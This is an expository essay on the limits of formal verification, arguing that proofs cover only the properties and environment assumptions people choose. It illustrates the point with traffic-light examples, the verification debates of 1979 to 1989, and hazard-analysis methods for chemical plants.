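# Who decides what to verify: the human choice of properties behind formal guarantees

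## What does a verified property guarantee, and what is left to human choice?

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to establish that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems. One well-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus note in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that seL4's proof shows the code matches its specification for every possible input. Testing cannot show this because it covers only the inputs somebody tried.

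A formal guarantee covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove. It is not evidence that they were the right properties or that none were missing. Tolmach and Klaus argue that this limit matters more now that AI models do much of the work of finding proofs, because as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the decisions that people make beforehand. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their reasoning is easy to check on a small example.

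### What goes into a proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to a verifier: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The system is what engineers design and control. The environment model is the set of assumptions in the proof about the hardware, people and surroundings the system will meet. A property is a precise statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false, and a specification is the set of properties the system must have. The verifier returns "yes" or "no", and usually supports a "no" with a counterexample, which is a possible run of the system in which the property fails.

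Suppose two roads meet at a junction, each with one light that is either red or green, and a controller switches the lights. The property is that the two lights are never green together. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, uses almost the same junction to define what a property is. It represents a behaviour as an endless sequence of the colours showing at each moment. A property is the set of sequences it allows, and a system has the property if every sequence the system can produce is in that set. For "never both green", the set contains every sequence with no moment when both lights are green.

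A program can prove this for the junction mechanically. The controller has a finite number of states, so the program can begin at the starting state, follow every possible switch, check each state it reaches, and stop when it finds no new ones. If none of these states has two greens, the property holds for runs of any length, because even an endless run passes only through states the program has checked. If one does have two greens, the path that led to it is the counterexample.

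This kind of search finds mistakes that people overlook. *A traffic light controller*, a tutorial for the verification tool SMV, designs a controller for a junction with northbound, southbound and eastbound traffic. An internal lock is meant to keep the east light red while north or south traffic is moving. In the tutorial's initial design, the tool finds a run in which the south light goes off just as the north light comes on. The code for the south light then clears the lock, and the east light can turn green across the path of northbound cars. A tester would see the fault only if a test reproduced that exact timing.

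### What "never both green" leaves open

After the tutorial's repair, the tool confirms that crossing lights are never green together. But the repaired controller can still freeze. If the north and south lights turn red at the same instant, the code for each light leaves the lock for the other to clear, and neither does. Eastbound traffic cannot get a green light while the lock is on, and northbound and southbound traffic cannot get one while an eastbound car is waiting, so every light stays red for ever. The proof is still correct, because crossing lights are not green together when every light is red.

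Engineers therefore distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a red light turning green. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) also uses traffic lights to explain the distinction. A system can satisfy many safety properties, in this technical sense, and still be dangerous. Adding the liveness property "each light turns green again and again" to the two-road junction rules out the frozen controller. It also rules out a fault found in a traffic-light specification from a University of Illinois course, where the light in one direction could stay green forever while the other road waited.

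Adding a third colour to the lights creates more gaps. The notes for Brown University's *CS195Y Lecture 23* (2017) list four properties for a junction of two one-way roads: the lights are never both green, at least one is always red, each light goes through its colours in order, and each eventually turns green. The second property refines the first, which alone would allow yellow on one road and green on the other. None of the four properties covers pedestrians.

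Suppose people cross each road while its light is red. The road is 12 metres wide, and the controller always holds the red for at least ten seconds (these figures are invented). If the red lasts exactly ten seconds, someone who steps off the kerb as it begins and walks at 1.2 metres per second just reaches the other side, but someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second still has four metres to go when the light turns green. Both properties proved so far still hold in that run.

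| Behaviour of the junction | Allowed by "never both green"? | Still allowed once each light must keep turning green? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights alternate and everyone clears the road in time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both lights green together | No | No | Yes |
| Both lights red for ever | Yes | No | Yes |
| A road turns green with a slow walker still on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The missing step

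We can describe the gap precisely with three sets. Let T be the set of behaviours the system can show in the modelled environment, P the set of behaviours that every chosen property allows, and H the set of harmful behaviours.

Verification proves that T lies inside P:

T ⊆ P

Safety needs T and H to have nothing in common:

T ∩ H = ∅

The second statement does not follow from the first. The slow walker's run is in T, because the controller can produce it, and in P, because no chosen property forbids it. It is also in H. What closes the gap is the coverage claim, the claim that the chosen properties together rule out every harm that matters:

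P ∩ H = ∅

The proof shows that every behaviour in T is in P. If the coverage claim holds, nothing in P is in H, so nothing in T is in H either. Each new property makes P smaller and so can only help, but the coverage claim fails if even one harmful behaviour remains in P. No further proof can fully settle that claim, because nobody has a complete formal description of H to prove it against.

A system can be safe even though its coverage claim is false. If the junction's timer happened to hold every red light for thirty seconds, the slow walker could cross safely, although no property mentions walkers. But that safety would depend on a detail outside the proof. If an engineer later shortened the red light to improve traffic flow, the crossing would become unsafe for the walker, and every check would still pass.

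In practice, engineers approach H through hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm in some conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of finding hazards, stress that the harm need not follow every time. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas while the wind blows away from the town, the gas may hurt nobody, but the release is still a hazard. At the junction, a green light for a road with a person still on it is a hazard even if the waiting driver sees the person and doesn't move.

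Turning a hazard into a property is the easy part. Leveson and Thomas invert the statement, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep minimum separation. The junction's hazard likewise becomes "no road turns green while a person is on it". This works only for hazards that somebody has listed. What belongs in H also depends on who is asked, because the handbook counts as a loss anything that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, including customer dissatisfaction. Drivers, ambulance crews and the city might disagree about whether a five-minute red is a harm or a nuisance.

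### From the model to the street

So far T describes a model. Let W be the set of behaviours that the actual junction can show in the actual street. The conclusion carries over from the model to the street only if W lies inside T, so the full chain is

W ⊆ T ⊆ P, with P ∩ H = ∅

and only the middle link is what the verifier proves. A model that is faithful in this sense need not be exact. It may include behaviours that never happen, so long as it leaves out none that do, and Seshia and colleagues call such a model over-approximate. The price is false alarms. If the model lets any driver do anything at any time, it contains crashes that no controller could prevent, and the verifier will report them all. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they add, it may be impossible even to list all the variables that the model should contain.

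A property can only mention things that the model records. Baier and Katoen illustrate this with two drinks machines. One selects soda or beer without input from the customer; the other has a button for each and blocks one of them at random. If the model records only payment, soda and beer, the two machines produce the same sequences, and no property of the kind Baier and Katoen define can distinguish them. Likewise, a model of the junction that records only colours contains no walkers, slow or fast, so it cannot represent the harm to them. Somebody has to add people to the model before anyone can state the property that would protect them.

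Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, want engineers to decide consciously, and in writing, which events in the world count. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. They ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profitability. Until somebody writes down which events count, the engineers can switch between these readings without noticing.

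### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished checking a system against its specification from checking the specification against what people need. In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with a shorter version from 1984, in which verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is the question "am I building the right product?" Formal verification answers the first question with unusual certainty. Validating a formal specification means judging whether it requires what people need, and the coverage claim is part of that judgment.

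Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides validation into two questions: whether we discovered and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether we did the same for all the relevant facts about the world in which the system will work. In his view, verification can be wholly objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation is always subjective.

NASA's *Product Validation* calls for trials with real users in realistic conditions, which yield evidence that can inform the choice of property. An engineer could time pedestrians at a crossing to find out what share cross 12 metres in ten seconds. But the engineer cannot determine by measurement how slow a walker the city ought to wait for, or whether everyone has overlooked some other group of road users.

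The blogger egdaylight quotes a harsher verdict from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". This is accurate, but "only" understates the result, since checking consistency across every reachable state exposed the lock fault in the three-way junction. Her point holds for the outer links of the chain, which connect a formal model to a street or a harm that no formal model describes completely.

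### Three decisions

People make three kinds of decision before a verifier can start: which properties to check, how to write each one down, and what to assume about the software's surroundings. Tolmach and Klaus show that even a small piece of software, a queue that several programs use at once, requires many of these decisions. Someone has to decide whether the proof should show that items leave in the order they arrived, that the programs can never block one another, or that the queue never corrupts memory. They also have to decide whether to assume that the machine can run out of memory. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and a valid proof is of little use if it proves the wrong one.

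Writing a property down correctly is harder than it looks, even when everyone agrees on the idea. One might write "drivers on the first road get their turn" as "the first light is green infinitely often". But Baier and Katoen list a sequence that satisfies this formula even though both lights are green at every moment. The formula also sets no deadline, so a light can satisfy it while making drivers wait a minute, then an hour, then a day, and so on without limit. Such errors are a separate subject from the choice of what to verify, since they can occur even when the property was well chosen.

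What a verified property guarantees can depend on assumptions about the system's surroundings. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) ask their students whether "never green in both directions" implies that crossing cars never collide. It does only under the added assumption that drivers obey the lights and cars work. The students can try to make that assumption unnecessary with steel walls that rise out of the road on red, or lights that control the cars by radio, but even those need power and working hardware. In the SMV tutorial, the proofs that every driver eventually gets a green light assume that no car sits at a green light for ever. If a car breaks down on the sensor, its light stays green, and traffic on the crossing road may wait without end. The proof that crossing lights are never green together does not use this assumption, so it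 still holds if a car breaks down.

A mistake in any of the three decisions can lead to the slow walker being injured. The people writing the specification may not have thought about pedestrians. They may have written "every red lasts at least ten seconds", which is precise and provable, but ten seconds is too short. Or they may have written the right property, "no road turns green while a person is on it", and proved it only because the environment model assumed that everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second. The accident is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A reviewer can compare a written property with its stated purpose, and can check a written assumption against how people actually walk. If nobody thought about pedestrians, the specification has no line about them for the reviewer to question.

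## Can the choice of properties itself be proved right?

A reviewer cannot question a line that is missing from the specification, so a proof that no line is missing would help. Such a proof would have to establish the coverage claim, P ∩ H = ∅, which means that none of the behaviours the chosen properties allow (P) are harmful (H). P is already formal, but H is the set of behaviours that in fact hurt people or take away something they care about, and someone has to write it down before anyone can prove anything about it.

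### The regress

Suppose the engineers at the junction define harm as a moving car and a person in the same place at the same moment. Call the set of behaviours that fit this definition H₁. The engineers can now try to prove P ∩ H₁ = ∅. If their model contains slow walkers and their properties allow a green light while one is still on the road, the attempt fails and the counterexample reveals the problem. That is useful, but the engineers wanted a result about H, and it follows only if their definition includes every actual harm:

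H ⊆ H₁

It does not. When an ambulance waits five minutes at a red light and its patient dies, the behaviour is in H, although no car has touched anyone. The engineers could write a second description of harm, H₂, that also counts such delays, and use it to test the first. The test fails, they widen H₁ until they can prove H₂ ⊆ H₁, and the chain becomes

H ⊆ H₂ ⊆ H₁

The proof covers only the right-hand link. The left-hand link is still unproved and has the same form as the original claim. Adding a third description would leave H ⊆ H₃ unproved, and so on. Each round proves a relation between two formal texts, so someone always has to judge whether the last text describes harm correctly.

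Proof can still make that judgment easier. A city councillor can evaluate the one-line property "No moving car touches a person", but the timing rules that guarantee it may run to pages. Once engineers have proved that the rules imply the property, the councillor only has to judge the property. Researchers who propose formal definitions of harm for AI systems hope for a similar benefit.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) open *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* with a quotation that raises the same difficulty. The logician J. Barkley Rosser imagines someone offering a precise definition to replace his vague feeling for logical correctness, and asks, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Applying this to software, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that because what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, at least one step between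 the two must be informal. They thought this was self-evident and were distressed to learn that it was controversial.

Pure mathematics is a partial exception. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, points out that a requirement can itself be a mathematical function, such as the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Engineers can then show rigorously that the requirement is correct, because what they want is already a formal object.

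Even the specification of a simple arithmetic program can be wrong. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a program that factors a number C, whose specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and its correctness proof is sound. If the specification then forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 removes those answers, but then no program can meet the specification for a prime such as 7. A mathematician can finish correcting this specification because people agree on what a useful factorisation is. For a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, Ladkin accepts that it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the requirements match what users intend.

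### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues raised the informal step only as a side point. They mainly argued that verification could not increase anyone's confidence in a program, because nobody would read the proofs. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referee it, restate it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere, which exposes errors. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. A verification of a 300-line program might run to 20,000 lines, and nobody would discuss it with a colleague. They predicted that no complex real-life program would ever receive the message "VERIFIED".

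That prediction failed. The seL4 kernel has its proof, and a computer can check such proofs whether or not anyone reads them. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude has written a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, for a single verification project. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that when an editor chose the 1979 paper for a book of classics, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach", which is a fair charge against what the paper said about automated proof.

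People still need to read specifications. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specifications of real systems are long, peculiar and always changing. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. A computer can check that a payroll program applies every rate as written, but only a person who knows the railway can notice that one is missing.

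Keles describes how this scrutiny worked for seL4 and for CompCert, a verified compiler. Other researchers reviewed both projects and built further verified systems on them, and the developers would have lost their reputations if they had proved something trivial. Both projects still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than reviewers can examine this closely. He wants people to stop using the phrase and always state which properties of which system have been verified.

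The 1979 paper also warns that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently. When a proof fails, engineers change one to fit the other until they match. If one engineer writes both and forgets pedestrians, the program and specification will match from the start despite the omission.

The other warning is about overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this decision to the *Titanic*. If engineers remove the backup because they trust a proof, a missing property does more damage than it would have without the proof.

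### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were not especially high and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. Smith told this story at a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war and said he thought a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

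Smith distinguishes the program, the world and a model that lies between them. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model, and a proof shows that the two agree. The proof doesn't show whether the model fits the world, which is where Smith thinks systems most commonly fail. He therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He thinks the gap between model and world is permanent, because a model has to leave things out to be usable, but the system acts in the world itself, including whatever the model left out. He gives an example much like the slow walker, a tractor he once saw caught half-way across a junction when the crossing light turned green, because the system had assumed a faster vehicle.

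Even a household appliance is hard to specify completely. Smith imagines a refrigerator contract that sets a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit, a price and a volume. A manufacturer could meet all these terms with a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when the door opens. A proof checker applies only the written terms, so it would accept such machines, which a human reader would rule out by common sense.

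He also asks whose intention counts. The people want peace, and the President thinks peace requires a strong defence. The Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, the weapons designers ask for systems that monitor radar signals, and a technician finally programs a response to the difference between two volts and four. A proof might show that the last few steps follow from one another, but it could not show that the first ones were wise.

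Ladkin objects that Smith makes the gap universal without good reason. Someone who calls a jacket red without mentioning its pockets has left something out but said nothing false. And if people could know the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it, so they must sometimes be able to describe the world directly. This is a fair reply to the claim that abstraction always distorts, but it does less to answer the coverage claim. Coverage needs more than true statements, since a description of the sky over Greenland could be entirely true and still omit the moon.

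### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) objected to verification on different grounds. In *Program Verification*, he argued that the term obscures the difference between an algorithm and a running program. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

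Ten researchers replied in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a parody, since verifiers had never promised absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised something very close to it. He also restated his thesis more narrowly, saying that verification cannot guarantee performance, so nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can. One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, who concludes, almost as Smith does, that verification shows only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

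The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who wanted to carry the proof down to logic gates, where the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter much. Barwise himself sees verification as applied mathematics, with the limits of all applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model and are only as useful as the model is faithful, though models of computers are unusually faithful.

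An omission in Barwise's article illustrates the difficulty. He quoted Hoare as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment", which make Hoare's claim depend on assumptions about the surroundings. Barwise replied that even the full sentence is ambiguous, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

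Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This also shows how little a verification may establish, because P, in the terms used for the junction, then contains every possible behaviour, including harmful ones.

Fetzer's argument is about whether a physical machine will behave as its mathematical description predicts. It has little bearing on the choice of properties, because even a machine that never failed would carry out a bad specification. Barwise's distinction between the correctness of a program and that of a whole computer system is more relevant. A correct system must carry out the intended task in the world, so the engineers also need a model of its users, including what they believe about the program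 and whether they can handle a mouse. Barwise writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is easy compared with modelling these users.

### Doubt about logic and doubt about knowledge

In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Doubt about logic concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Doubt about knowledge concerns whether the premises describe the requirements, hazards and environment accurately and completely. Rushby argues that formal methods can in principle remove doubt about logic, but that addressing doubt about knowledge requires human experience and insight.

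A tool found the lock fault in the three-way junction, which was a matter of logic, but the slow walker and the moon are matters of knowledge. Leveson thinks most of the danger comes from this second kind of problem. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

Nuclear engineers had faced the problem of completeness before Smith and Fetzer wrote. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. Its analysts used event trees, which trace an initial fault forwards to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but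 judged that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. It also concluded that nobody can make such trees mathematically complete, and that analysts can at best show with reasonable assurance that what they left out contributes little to the risk.

Logic alone cannot always show that a tree's branches cover every case. It can for "the pump works or it does not", but not for "the pump fails through wear, a leak or loss of power", which is a list somebody compiled from experience. An analyst can make the list exhaustive by adding a branch for "any other cause", but would not know from that branch what to inspect and would have no basis for assigning it a probability.

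### Unforeseen causes of foreseen harms

Checking can cover more than what people have already anticipated, as memory safety shows. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it has no right to use. Many attacks on software send a program an input that makes it violate this rule, for example by writing past the end of the space reserved for a name. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an essay by Mike Dodds, gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose borrow checker guarantees that programs written in the safe part of the language will not produce memory errors.

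The guarantee covers every input:

for every input x and every step t, the program running on x accesses only permitted memory at step t

The programmer doesn't have to predict which x an attacker will choose or what trick lies behind it, because the statement covers every x. An attack invented years from now will also fail if it depends on a forbidden memory access.

The programmer must foresee the kind of bad state, but not necessarily the harm it could cause. A programmer who rules out forbidden memory writes to prevent crashes also stops a thief or blackmailer whose attack relies on such a write. But the same guarantee doesn't stop a memory-safe banking program from paying the wrong account, because that error involves no forbidden memory access.

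For a proof to cover an unforeseen cause of failure, the environment model must also allow for that cause. If the proof assumes that memory chips keep what a program stores in them, it does not cover a fault that flips a bit.

The same distinction applies to the moonrise. Suppose the designers had tried to prove that the system never reports an attack when there are no missiles. If they had assumed that only missiles produce missile-like echoes, the proof could have succeeded and the moon would still have caused the alarm. The proof would have failed if they had allowed any echo at any time, because a missile-like echo could then arrive when no missile exists, and they would have found this counterexample without having to think of the moon. Smith sees no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed the problem, which is true of a proof under the narrow assumption. He grants only that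 trying to construct a proof often finds simple bugs, such as the factoring program's answer of 1 and 14.

Under the wide assumption that any echo is possible, no program that relies on echoes alone can meet the property and still warn of a real attack. The designers would have had to add another source of evidence, as the people at the 1960 meeting did when they considered where Khrushchev was, or narrow the assumption to the echoes they thought possible. If they had narrowed it, they might have forgotten the moon again.

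### The broadest properties

If broad properties stop unforeseen causes of failure, it makes sense to check the broadest ones available, such as full functional correctness. This requires everything a program does at its boundary to match a complete description of what it should do. It rules out every coding error that would produce a different result, including those nobody thought of. The question is then whether the description is right, rather than which properties to check.

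Many systems have no such description. Dodds, whose employer sells formal methods, says that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit formal specification. They have clear boundaries and clean mathematical descriptions that stay much the same as the systems change, and their designers and users agree about what they should do. He thinks that verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be "merely expensive", but he doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification for a web browser. Browsers have manuals and user stories, but these are hard to turn into formal statements. Full functional correctness cannot be proved for most software, because most software is more like a browser than a compiler.

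Even a full description, where one exists, covers only what its writers chose to include. If it specifies what a program must return but sets no deadline, a correct program may answer too late to be useful. If it includes an unfair payroll rule, a correct program will apply that rule to everyone.

Non-interference is a broad secrecy property that requires a secret input to make no difference to what an outsider can observe. A single run cannot show a violation, because an engineer has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and check whether the outsider sees the same thing in both. The property covers every way of encoding a secret in the visible output, including ways no engineer has imagined.

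The guarantee then depends on what the outsider is assumed to see. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) assumes an observer who sees the sequence of published values but not their timing, and who cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped. Suppose a program checks a guess at a secret number and always publishes "done", but takes a second longer when the first digit is right. The program satisfies this version of the property, but anyone with a stopwatch can learn the digit. An engineer could add timing to what the observer sees, and would then have to decide whether to include power consumption and heat too.

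Strict non-interference also forbids behavior that people want. A login screen must reveal whether a password is correct, which is a fact about a secret. Someone therefore has to decide which leaks are acceptable, and a proof can only confirm that the program allows no others.

### The finite rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle also proves a theorem about the limits of such checks, in a setting where an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on the value of a secret, and it must eventually answer every input.

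A rulebook is exact if it covers every program in its category and no others. None of these rules can have exact rulebooks for both violators and compliant programs. For the forbidden operation, violators can have an exact rulebook, because the step at which the violation occurs is the evidence, but compliant programs cannot. For the other two rules, neither category can have one.

The argument for the forbidden operation relies on Turing's halting problem. For any computation M, one can write a program that runs M and performs the forbidden operation if M stops. This program is compliant exactly when M never stops. A complete rulebook of compliant programs would therefore provide, for every computation that never stops, checkable evidence that it never stops, and Turing's result implies that no method can do this. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that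 is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, so it is compliant exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, but a checker that is always right must then spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% broke the rule against the forbidden operation, and a 128-step test caught every identified violator.

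The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems. The junction's controller has a finite number of states, so a tool can check them all. A checker can also reject some harmless programs so that it can be sure about the ones it accepts. For example, eBPF, a deployed mechanism for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, admits only those that its verifier can prove safe.

The theorem also has no bearing on whether anyone chose the right rules. It limits proofs that programs obey a rule (T ⊆ P in the notation used earlier), and a gatekeeper that could somehow solve the halting problem would still perfectly enforce a bad rule if given one. Pérez-Acle takes the rule as fixed and known, and he notes that the forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm.

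Two results in his appendix bear more directly on the choice of properties. One is that no fixed pair of rule languages can express every division of programs into permitted and forbidden. A language contains only as many rules as there are whole numbers, but the possible divisions form a larger infinity. This does not show that people would ever want a division that the pair cannot express, and another language might express it.

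The other result, which matters more in practice, is that a finite rule built from yes-or-no tests cannot separate two behaviours that give the same answers to every test. In Pérez-Acle's example, the only tests are whether a number is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. No finite combination of them picks out the even numbers, but adding a single test for evenness does. The junction model had the same defect because it recorded only colours and had no test for people. Engineers cannot use the result to discover that such a test is missing.

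## How do safety engineers choose which hazards to check, and how many do they miss?

Safety engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search, to look for a system's hazards before any cause harm. A team goes through the design piece by piece and asks a fixed set of questions about each piece. Engineers can then address each hazard on the list by proving a property, adding an alarm or strengthening a pipe.

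Much of the evidence on how well engineers identify hazards comes from chemical plants. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that American and European rules require operators of hazardous plants to study what could go wrong.

### A methanol tank under HAZOP

The most common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, according to Primatech's *Comparison of Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Methods* (2017). Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace it to work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963. The University of Idaho's *HAZOP* gives the basic steps. The team selects a component, notes what the designers intend it to do, and picks a quantity such as flow or pressure. The team combines that quantity with a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to form a deviation, then looks for its causes and consequences.

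Suppose a pump moves methanol, which is poisonous and flammable, from a road tanker into a storage tank. The designers intend the pump to move 5,000 litres through a pipe and then stop. The team starts with the pipe and applies each guide word to the flow.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | Someone left a valve closed | The pump overheats | A switch that stops the pump |
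| More | Flow continues after the tank is full | The level switch sticks | Methanol spills and may ignite | An overflow pipe back to the tanker |
| Less | Too little reaches the tank | The hose leaks | Methanol collects on the ground | A pressure test before pumping |
| Reverse | Methanol runs back out of the tank | The pump stops with the valve open | Methanol escapes at the hose | A one-way valve |
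| Other than | The wrong liquid arrives | The wrong tanker connects | An unexpected reaction | A sample before pumping |

The team then does the same for the tank's level, pressure and temperature. "Less pressure" might lead someone to realise that draining the tank with its vent closed would create a vacuum and could crush it. The guide words ensure that somebody asks about low pressure, but if nobody present knows that a vacuum can crush a tank, the team may write "no credible cause" and move on.

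### Parts, combinations and commands

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers start by listing each part of the equipment, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do. For the tank's level switch, they would ask what happens if it sticks at "full", sticks at "not full" or loses power. This is a good way to find a single part whose failure matters, but because the analysts usually take one part at a time, they can overlook combinations of failures, as well as accidents in which nothing breaks.

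Fault trees, which the Reactor Safety Study used to trace failures back to their causes, help analysts examine combinations of failures. For example, the methanol might overflow only if the level switch fails and the operator also misses the rising level. To use invented figures, if the switch fails in 1 filling out of 100, the operator misses a rising level 1 time in 10, and the two failures are independent, the tank overflows in 1 filling out of 1,000. But if the operator's display takes its reading from the same switch, one fault defeats both safeguards, and the tank overflows in about 1 filling out of 100. An analyst who doesn't know about the shared switch will draw the wrong tree. Analysts also need to name the unwanted event before they can start, and a tree for an overflow won't show how the tank could be crushed.

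System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Following Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. This can reveal how an accident could happen even when every part works as designed.

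*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a fault of this kind at a Danish chemical plant. A sensor on a weighing machine stopped the flow of waste into a drum when the pointer reached 100 kilograms. Waste still in the pipe carried the pointer past the sensor to 107, so if the operator pressed the button again, nothing would stop the drum from overfilling. The engineers noticed this only when they tried out the plant.

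Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that traditional methods such as fault trees overlook important causes of accidents, including flawed requirements. He co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the drum example supports his point. STPA can also miss hazards, because analysts can examine only the commands and controllers they have drawn. If they leave the tanker driver out of the diagram, they will not ask what happens when the driver disconnects the hose early.

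The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, compared HAZOP, failure mode analysis, fault trees, STPA and another method for the digital control systems of nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method in its current form could deal with all the hazards, and suggested combining two existing methods instead of inventing another. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States then combined STPA and fault trees into one method.

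### Counting the misses at one plant

Taylor and colleagues measured how much it helps to combine methods. They studied a plant that separated methanol from another product, urethane, in batches, and applied one method after another while the company designed and built the plant. They fixed the procedures in advance so that the project could serve as an experiment.

The analysts began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They then did an action error analysis, asking what would happen if the operator did each step of the operating instructions too early, too late, for too long, to the wrong object or not at all. In total, they found roughly 200 significant hazards that someone could have found from the diagrams. The HAZOP found 35% of these, and adding the action error analysis raised the share to 99%. A checklist built from about 2,000 past accidents took 20 minutes to apply and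 raised it to 99.5%, and checks by safety officers found the rest.

The HAZOP did badly because the team did not yet have the operating procedures. In a batch plant, a valve that should be open during one step should be closed during the next. Without the procedures, the team had no reason to ask whether an operator might leave a valve open from the previous step.

People disagree about whether a hazard list can ever be complete. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. He thinks a team should state an objective criterion and show that it has found every hazard the criterion covers. Teams can do this, but much depends on the criterion. The Danish HAZOP was meant to cover every disturbance in the plant's physical state, and Taylor and colleagues thought that in principle it did. The team still missed 65% of the hazards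 on the diagrams, largely because many of them came from the order of operations.

The engineers found about 20 more hazards only when they checked and started the finished plant. The studies done at a desk had found about 90% of all the hazards identified. Some of the later ones involved details that the drawings did not show. For example, the drain cocks on a steam jacket pointed so that hot water would bounce off a nearby pipe and splash the operator.

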